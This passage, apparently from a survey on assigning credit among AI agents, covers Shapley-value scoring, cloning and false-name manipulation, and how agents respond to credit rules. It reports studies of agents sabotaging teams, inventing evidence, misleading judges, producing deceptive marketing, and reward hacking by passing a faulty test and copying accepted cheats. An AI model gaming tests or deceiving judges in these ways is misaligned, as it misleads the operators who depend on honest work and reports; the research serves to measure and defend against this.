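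Rescoring can still miss the best team, and the result depends on whether the operator adds agents to an empty team or removes them from a full one. In the fund, adding agents one at a time fails at the first step because no agent earns anything alone. In other teams, both methods can fail. Suppose six leads are worth 10 each. X finds leads 1 to 4, Y finds 1, 2 and 5, and Z finds 3, 4 and 6. An operator who adds agents will choose X and then Y or Z, for a total of 50, although Y and Z together would earn 60. An operator who removes agents will drop X first, which leaves the best team of two. But if there is room for only one agent, the operator will end up with Y or Z, which earns 30, although X alone would earn 40.

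If an addition never does harm and never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, repeatedly adding the item that helps most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result for a set of that size. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this guarantee for choosing training data. The example with six leads meets both conditions, but the fund fails the second because A adds nothing alone and 90 once C is included.

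The main drawback of rescoring is that it takes many more runs. Scoring twenty agents once by leave-one-out takes 20 runs of smaller teams, while cutting the team to ten and rescoring before each removal takes 155.

### When Data Shapley does no better than chance

The theorem mentioned earlier from *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* applies to any procedure that uses only Shapley values to judge which of two datasets is better. Such a procedure has one lowest success rate over all cases in which the first dataset is at least as good, and another over all cases in which the second is better. Wang and colleagues prove that these two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. This is because a table of coalitions has far more numbers than there are players, so many different tables give the same Shapley values.

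In the paper's example, three suppliers provide training data on three subjects. In one case, each supplier covers a different subject, so any two cover two thirds of the subjects. In the other, suppliers 1 and 2 both cover the same two subjects and supplier 3 covers the last one. Every supplier has a Shapley value of one third in both cases, but in the second case suppliers 1 and 2 together cover only two thirds of the subjects, while suppliers 1 and 3 cover all of them. The proof extends to leave-one-out credit.

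The theorem covers the worst case, and Data Shapley often does better on real data. Wang and colleagues also prove that it picks the best set when the data consists of good and bad examples, the operator wants to select exactly as many examples as there are good ones, and replacing a bad example with a good one never does harm. Consistent with this, their experiments on clean datasets found that choosing the examples with the highest values was at best slightly better than choosing at random. When they gave many examples the wrong label, choosing by value did about as well as the best of 50,000 random choices, or better. For a chain of agents, this suggests that Shapley values are more useful for finding a broken agent than for choosing among competent agents whose work overlaps.

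Later work supports the point about overlap. In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that existing ways of valuing data fell 8% to 24% short of the best possible sequence of choices. The values became a worse guide when the researchers made the examples within each class more alike.

Tian and colleagues repair the method by keeping a separate credit for each test question. The case of A, B and D shows how this works. Suppose that A and B both solve the same 60 tasks and that D solves 25 others. A and B each get a credit of ½ on each of their 60 tasks, and D gets 1 on each of its 25. The score of a team is then

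Σ over tasks of [1 − e^(−λ × the team's total credit on that task)]

so extra credit on a task that the team already covers counts for less. The operator adds whichever agent raises this score most. With λ = 2, A comes first. Adding B would then raise the score by 14.0 and adding D would raise it by 21.6, so D comes next. With λ = 0.5, however, the method would still choose B. Tian and colleagues report that the choice of λ made little difference in their tests, where the method beat both random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every size. Those tests used training data, not agents. The method takes almost no extra computation, because anyone who calculates Shapley values for average accuracy already has the results for each question.

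### Removing agents in stages

*Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Tritthart and Zehle, 2026) applies repeated scoring to agents. Its method, CATS, starts with a pool of agents and every possible link between them. In each round, it samples several teams and runs them on the same tasks. A language model then compares the traces and assigns credit, as in CANTANTE. Links to agents with above-average credit become more likely in the next round. CATS deletes links that become too unlikely, along with any agent that no link can reach. After four rounds, the operator uses the best team from the last round.

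On a programming benchmark, the chosen teams solved 48.0% of problems with 6,700 tokens each. A similar search that used only the team's score chose teams that solved 42.7% with 14,700 tokens. These are averages of three searches whose results overlapped, and Tritthart and Zehle did not tune the score-only search separately. On an easier benchmark, the two methods were nearly equally accurate.

A second experiment is more informative about credit. Six of the ten agents in the pool had instructions to sabotage the team, for example by inventing evidence or overwriting the answer. The search had no information about which six.

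| | Saboteurs kept (average) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CATS | 0 | 59.7% |
| random search | 2.0 | 57.7% |
| search by team score | 1.3 | 24.3% |

Random search found teams that did almost as well as those from CATS but still contained saboteurs. An operator looking only at the outcome would have had little reason to prefer the CATS teams.

*Roles with Rails* (2026) uses credit more cautiously. Credit ranks agents and routes work, but a low score cannot delete a checker, a role that finishes the work, or the last agent with a necessary ability. This rule would have saved one of the fund's scouts. It also protects against random error, but somebody has to know in advance which abilities the team needs.

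### Agents that matter only in some runs

A checker may add nothing in 98 of 100 runs and prevent failure in the other two. Its average credit is then tiny, but if it is removed permanently, those two runs fail. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding during each run whether the next agent is worth calling.

Xu and colleagues studied a chain with a planner, two agents that each solve the problem, a verifier and a summariser. Records of complete runs can't show whether skipping the verifier is safe, so the researchers reran the tasks, leaving out one agent at a time, and trained a small model to predict when skipping an agent would do no harm.

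On one set of 100 programming problems, always skipping the verifier lowered the success rate from 63% to 61%. In the two additional failures, both solvers had written the same wrong program and the verifier had corrected it. The new method skips the verifier only if the prediction is favourable and both programs pass the available tests. Otherwise it runs the verifier and may skip the summariser instead. It skipped the verifier on 57 of the problems, kept the success rate at 63% and used 31% fewer tokens.

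Agreement between the solvers would have been a poor substitute for the tests. The two programs had the same structure in 94 of the 100 cases, including the two that needed the verifier. On multiple-choice questions, too, both solvers sometimes chose the same wrong option. Over six sets of tasks with one 7-billion-parameter model, the method used 9% to 31% fewer tokens without lowering average accuracy on any set.

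A fixed rule is sometimes enough. In another workflow, where two agents debated before a critic and a finaliser, always omitting the same late step gave the same accuracy and savings as the learned rule. An operator can check whether a fixed rule is enough by rerunning a sample of tasks without the agent and looking at the loss on each task as well as the average.

### Better agents and worse groups

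Training also selects, but among an agent's possible behaviours. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compared credit rules in a task where agents search software documentation for planted contradictions. The group submits every pair of contradictory passages that any member reports. Its score is

F1 = 2h / (r + t)

where h is the number of correct claims, r the number of claims and t the number of contradictions in the documents. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 steps in groups of four and tested it in groups of four and eight on new documents. Precision is the share of claims that were correct.

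| | F1, groups of four | Precision, groups of four | F1, groups of eight | Precision, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| reward for own success | 7.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| team reward | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

When He and colleagues tested an agent trained on its own success, its F1 by itself more than doubled. But groups of these agents did worse than untrained groups, and the larger groups lost almost half their score.

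This can happen because of how F1 is calculated. Adding a claim with probability q of being correct raises the expected score only if q is greater than F1/2. Suppose an agent working alone has an F1 of 8% and its group has 20%. Adding a claim with a 6% chance of being correct then raises the agent's expected score, because the threshold is 4%, but lowers the group's, where the threshold is 10%. Correct claims also overlap between agents and count only once for the group, while each different wrong claim counts against it.

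He and colleagues illustrate the three rules with a run that has four contradictions to find and uses a simpler score. Each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 0.0625.

| Agent's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| two correct, one of them shared | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| the shared correct one and one wrong | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
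| three wrong | −0.188 | 0.25 | −0.188 |

Rewarding each agent for its own success counts the shared claim twice. The team reward gives the third agent as much credit as the others, although that agent only lowered the score. Team rewards made agents careless here, but they can also leave an agent idle, as with the earlier reasoner that stopped working. Only the Shapley method divides the credit for the shared claim and assigns each error to the agent that made it.

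In a related test, the reward was an agent's own share of the contradictions found, with no penalty for errors. During training, the number of claims per run rose from 0.8 to 36, and precision fell from 34% to 5%.

Shapley credit took unusually little compute here because the group submits a list. The value of a coalition is the score of its members' combined claims, so nobody has to rerun the agents. This measures the effect of removing an agent's claims but not its messages, which may have helped other agents find their own claims. He and colleagues therefore passed half of each positive share on to the agents whose messages the claimant had cited, and mixed in a small team reward. In another version of the task, Shapley shares worked about as well without passing credit to cited agents.

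The comparison covers one small model and one kind of task. In groups of eight, Shapley credit raised F1 by only 0.6 points over the untrained model, so its clearest benefit was fewer false claims. The harm from rewarding each agent for its own success was much larger, which is a reason not to choose agents by how well they do alone.

### Traits that nobody meant to select

Price's equation applies to any measurable trait, even one that isn't part of the credit rule. If agents with high credit also tend to write more, selection will make the population wordier.

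In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) bred agents under two payment rules. Each market had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their prompts. For 25 rounds, they answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents didn't know the rules and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

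| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that answered without working anything out lasted longer, and their prompts spread. Some of the final prompts described the agent as "a silent calculator" or included the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one original agent. The rule never rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy and answer length correlated at 0.82 across agents, so selecting for short answers also selected for inaccurate ones.

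The random replacements help separate the two parts of Price's equation, selection and transmission. Without selection, any consistent change has to come from transmission, which here is the model's rewriting of prompts. Accuracy rose in this group, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse to 10%.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they knew accuracy and length were linked, and a market that paid for wrong answers. A real buyer would probably notice that 90% of the sums were wrong, but the danger is greater where answers are hard to check. Economy of Minds selects agents in a similar way but pays them for the outcome of the task, so they can't survive just by being cheap.

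The same thing can happen when training changes a single model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive Price's equation for this case, with the model's possible responses as the population. If a response either has a trait or doesn't, whatever the state of the model, the transmission term is zero and

change in how common the trait is = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others, and ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training spreads or suppresses it in this way although the reward doesn't target it.

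In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer. When 10% or 25% of the training hints were correct, there was almost no effect. When 75% or 90% were correct, two of the three training runs at each level produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. The sum of the covariances was within 0.016 of the measured change.

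Following hints was relevant in those runs because a model earns a high reward by copying hints that are right 90% of the time. An agent in a chain can similarly learn to agree with another agent that is usually right. Its credit looks good until the other agent makes a mistake, which is when a second opinion is most needed.

Price's equation accounts for such changes after they happen but doesn't predict them, because the covariances shift during training. Soubki and colleagues suggest tracking unwanted traits throughout training and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. Both steps work only for traits that someone has thought of and found a way to measure.

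## How agents respond to a known credit rule

The agents in the simulated arithmetic market didn't know how they would earn money, but selection still made them careless. Agents or suppliers that know the credit rule can adapt on purpose, by choosing different work, entering copies of themselves or tailoring their output to the judge. Training can also fit a model's behaviour to a rule that the model has never read. A rule that measured contributions well at first may become less accurate as behaviour adapts to it.

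### When fair credit rewards the worse result

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that some of these bad incentives follow from fairness itself, even if everyone's contribution is known exactly. In the paper's model, a creator can reach a result in several ways, such as building on an existing software library or writing everything from scratch. The creator knows the credit rule and picks the way that earns the most credit. The rule is incentive compatible if the way the creator picks is always one that produces the most value.

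Their proof uses a simple case with one other agent:

| Creator's choice | Value of the result | Creator's credit | Other agent's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| build on the other agent's work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| work alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The other agent's work is enough to produce the value of 1, so the creator adds nothing by building on it. Working alone earns the creator slightly more credit but produces a value of only 0.01, a loss of 99%. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number can bring the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

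Three conditions force these credits. Efficiency again requires the credits to add up to the value of the result. Nullity gives nothing to an agent that would add nothing under any of the creator's choices. By itself, nullity would allow some credit for building, because the creator does add something when working alone. The third condition, submodularity, rules this out. Any two tables of values can be combined into a table of the larger entries and a table of the smaller ones, and submodularity requires that an agent's credits under these two tables add up to no more than its credits under the original two. The idea is that overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit when considered together. Any rule that satisfies additivity, such as the Shapley value, also satisfies submodularity.

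If the creator has built on the other agent's work, the table of values can be split into two parts, one with the values for this choice and one with the values for working alone, each with zeros everywhere else. The part for working alone gives the actual result a value of 0, so by efficiency nobody gets credit from it (the model doesn't allow negative credit). Taking the larger of each pair of matching entries restores the full table, and taking the smaller leaves only zeros. By submodularity, no agent can get more credit from the full table than from the part for the choice actually made. Both give the same total credit, so no agent can get less either. Credit therefore depends only on what the creator did, and the creator added nothing to the result, so its credit is 0.

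This is a worst case. If the result also needed the creator's work, the Shapley value would give the creator half, and building would be the better choice unless working alone was worth more than 0.5. A milder conflict would remain if, for example, scout B could either help scout A with a lead worth 100 or find one alone worth 60. B would get 50 for helping and 60 for working alone, so B would work alone and the fund would lose 40.

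When Doron-Arad and Mossel drop the submodularity condition, they can satisfy the other two and give the creator the right incentive. One such rule divides the value equally among all agents that could have contributed under at least one choice. The creator then gets 0.5 for building and 0.005 for working alone, so it builds. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare the rule to citations and lists of software dependencies, which acknowledge relevant work without weighing it. The rule ignores how much each agent contributed, so the other agent gets half the credit even for a result that didn't use its work. To apply the rule, an operator would need to know which agents could have contributed to results that nobody produced.

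The theorem is less of a problem in training, because credit there doesn't have to add up to the value of the outcome. A team reward gives the creator 1 for building and 0.01 for working alone. A difference reward with working alone as the fixed action gives it 0.99 for building and 0 for working alone. But leave-one-out credit still favours working alone, because the better result would be the same with the creator removed.

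Credit may have to be unequal to encourage good work. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, Wu (2023) shows that rewarding the researcher who makes a breakthrough differently from the others can lead to efficient effort on risky projects, even if collaborators can't observe how hard their partners work. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes earlier findings that seemingly unfair practices, such as giving famous scientists extra recognition, can help spread researchers efficiently across problems.

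### Cloning under the Shapley value

AI agents are easy to copy, so a supplier can enter the same agent twice under different names. Suppose A and a rival B are equally good, and either is enough to earn 60. The Shapley value gives them 30 each. If A's supplier adds an exact copy of A, each of the three agents gets 20, and the supplier's total rises to 40. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the same example with two sellers of identical data, and argues that fairness for goods that anyone can copy freely must also include robustness to replication.

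Cloning an agent has the opposite effect when its partner is indispensable. If A and C earn 90 together and nothing alone, each gets 45. If A's supplier adds a clone of A, either copy can replace the other, but C is still indispensable. C's credit rises to 60 and the two copies get 15 each, so the supplier's total falls from 45 to 30.

Both results follow from a formula in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020). If agent i adds one clone to a team of n agents, and the clone adds nothing once the original is present,

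change in total credit = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × (n − 2|S| − 1) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum again runs over the coalitions without i. The middle factor is positive for small coalitions and negative for large ones, so cloning shifts weight from what an agent adds to large groups to what it adds to small ones. With two agents, the weights change from ½ and ½ to ⅔ for what A adds alone and ⅓ for what it adds to the other agent. Against B this gives ⅔ × 60 = 40, and with C it gives ⅓ × 90 = 30.

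In the fund, A has a rival, B, and an indispensable partner, C. A adds 0 alone, an average of 45 when it joins one other agent, and 10 when it joins both. Each of these numbers has a weight of ⅓, but if A's supplier adds a clone of A, the weights become ½, ⅓ and ⅙. The supplier's total credit then falls from 18.3 to 16.7. B's credit falls further, from 18.3 to 11.7, and C's rises to 71.7. But if the fund treats C as fixed and divides the 100 between the scouts alone, cloning raises the supplier's total from 50 to 63.3. Cloning can therefore help or hurt the supplier, depending on whom the fund counts as a player.

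Han and colleagues prove that if an agent never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one within it, cloning can't lower a supplier's Shapley total. Each copy brings the total closer to what the agent could earn by itself. Against B, the total rises from 30 to 40 with one added copy, 45 with two and 48 with three.

Leave-one-out credit removes this temptation, because an agent and its perfect clone both get zero credit. However, a supplier could then reduce a rival's credit to zero by copying the rival's agent.

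### Rules that resist copies and false names

Han and colleagues also studied rules that give less weight to small coalitions. The Banzhaf value, an older relative of the Shapley value, averages an agent's marginal contributions over all coalitions equally. Their own Robust Shapley value keeps the ordinary weights for large coalitions and reduces those for small ones. For A and B, which compete for 60, the rules give:

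| Rule | A's supplier, before and after cloning | B, before and after | Total paid after cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 30, 40 | 30, 20 | 60 |
| Banzhaf | 30, 30 | 30, 15 | 45 |
| Robust Shapley | 30, 20 | 30, 10 | 30 |

Under the last two rules, A's supplier no longer gains from cloning, but B loses even more than under the ordinary Shapley value, and part of the 60 is left unassigned. Scaling the credits up to 60 would restore the incentive to clone, since each of the three identical agents would get 20 again. In the case with the indispensable partner, the Banzhaf value would instead assign too much credit, 112.5 for an outcome of 90.

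In every row, A's supplier receives two thirds of the credit awarded, because all three rules treat identical agents equally. An operator who assigns future work in proportion to credit would still reward the clone. Avoiding this requires a way to recognise copies or a different measure of value. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value assigned to each coalition. In a test where one of two data suppliers entered four extra copies, both still received equal totals.

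Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, group items that look like copies and calculate credit for each group. In tests with eight simulated data suppliers, an attacker that used duplicates and false names raised its Shapley payment by 74%. With grouping, the attacker received 96% of what it would have earned by acting honestly.

Grouping by similarity doesn't help when a supplier splits its work into different pieces. Suppose A's supplier divides A's job between two agents, and C needs both. All three are now indispensable and get 30 each, so the supplier's total rises from 45 to 60. A supplier can therefore gain Shapley credit by cloning an agent that has a rival or splitting one that has an indispensable partner. Burnat and Davidson use this kind of split to prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to every reported name and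 also make false names unprofitable. In their tests, dividing data among three names raised the attacker's payment by about 60%, with or without grouping by similarity, and only knowing who owned each name prevented this gain.

Mistaken grouping can leave an attacker with more than it would receive if there were no defence. With a false-merge rate of 40% and equal shares within each group, the attacker received 2.46 times its honest payment. Sharing by the number of distinct items roughly halved this effect. A chain of agents would be prone to such mistakes because two honest scouts that independently find the same lead can look like copies.

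Charging suppliers for each extra name limits splitting without the need to detect it. In the example, splitting A's job into two, three or four pieces raises the supplier's total to 60, 67.5 or 72. If the charge is 5 per extra name, the supplier gains by adding a third name but not a fourth. The charge also applies to honest suppliers that need several agents.

Suppliers can also change which agents they register together. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each company counts as one player, an owner of data can often gain by splitting it among "shell companies". In the fund, however, an owner of both scouts gains by combining them, since it gets 50 by registering them as one player and 36.7 by registering them separately. Lee and colleagues prove that only one rule meets their fairness conditions and is unaffected by such regrouping. It calculates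 each member's Shapley value and adds up the values for each owner. The owner of the scouts then gets 36.7 either way, but it can still add clones or split an agent's job.

### Winning over the judge

When a judge decides who gets credit, agents can gain by changing the record the judge reads. Records can also mislead when no agent intends it. In *XYEval* (2026), when users' requests contained misleading suggestions, agents presented ideas as their own more than twice as often as they did without those suggestions. A judge looking for the source of a bad idea could therefore blame the wrong party. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer longer records even when the extra steps add no value. If they do, training on their scores would teach agents to add unnecessary steps.

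Giving judges tools to check the work themselves only partly protects them from being misled. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models the full record of a task and tools to run code, inspect files or query databases. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the work as failed because of the note.

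In between 67% and 75% of these reversals for the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two smaller models more often stopped checking early or made up evidence. A false claim of failure worked better than a false claim of success on four of the five sets of tasks. In a chain, it may therefore be easier for an agent to discredit another agent's good work than to hide its own mistakes.

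An agent can usually write only in the middle of the record, where the note had about half as much effect as in the judge's instructions. But a much weaker remark, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. These judges decided only whether work had succeeded. Dividing credit leaves more room for opinion and could be easier to influence.

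Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on one of the judges. The best was an instruction not to trust earlier verdicts, which reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the judge also ignored useful warnings more often, and the share of wrong verdicts corrected by a note fell from 30% to 12%. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends grading what external systems have recorded instead of an agent's account of its work. The fund could check from its server logs which scout opened a filing first, but not whether the scout interpreted it well.

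Training for a judge's approval can also teach a model to mislead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, despite the same kind of instruction.

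### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents also learn from seeing which work earns credit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass only by cheating, usually by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

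Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record worked without it, 4 of 68 cheated. Knowing the rule was enough to increase cheating, even though nobody was training or paying the agents.

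When a team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The record gave agents both a working method and apparent permission to use it. To separate these two influences, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and 68% copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

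Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When the team's chat contained a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record showed it as accepted. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When these agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But in a separate experiment that continued in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

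Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems that agents couldn't pass honestly, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would cheat when honest work can succeed. The results do show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves once it sees what the rule accepts.

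### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence against gaming is to hide the scores. In the credibility system for teams with saboteurs, Ebrahimi and colleagues never show agents their contribution scores, "to prevent strategic gaming". This makes it harder for agents to game the rule deliberately, but training or selection can still fit them to it. It also prevents honest suppliers from checking their pay or learning how to improve. Numerai gave up a score that contributors couldn't calculate themselves partly for this reason.

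Stakes and audits make cheating expensive. Suppose a cheat gains 20, the operator audits a share p of runs, and an audit always detects the cheat, cancels the gain and takes the agent's stake. Cheating stops being profitable when the stake reaches

20 × (1 − p) / p

A stake of 20 is enough if the operator audits half of all runs, but it has to be 180 if the operator audits only one run in ten. If the operator wrongly accuses 5% of the honest agents it audits at that lower rate, each honest agent loses an average of 0.9 per run. Large stakes can also keep out good agents with little money or low confidence, like the model in MarketBench that bid too cautiously to win work. A stake deters only someone who bears the loss, such as the agent's owner, unless the operator also includes the loss in the agent's training reward.

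Delaying payment gives the operator time to find cheats, and the unpaid money can serve as a stake. A supplier that earns 10 a week and waits 12 weeks for payment is owed about 120 at any time. If the operator can cancel all of it, that is enough to deter the cheat worth 20 when audits cover 15% of runs. But the supplier has to cover its expenses while it waits, and agents that learn from their pay learn more slowly.

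Vaid's results suggest that the operator should delay acceptance as well as payment, since agents often copied a cheat even after an audit had reversed its approval. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their work to. The operator then has to write extra tests and keep them secret. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying. Keeping all work out of the record until it passes would be stricter, but it would slow the chain, because other agents couldn't build on good work until it was checked.
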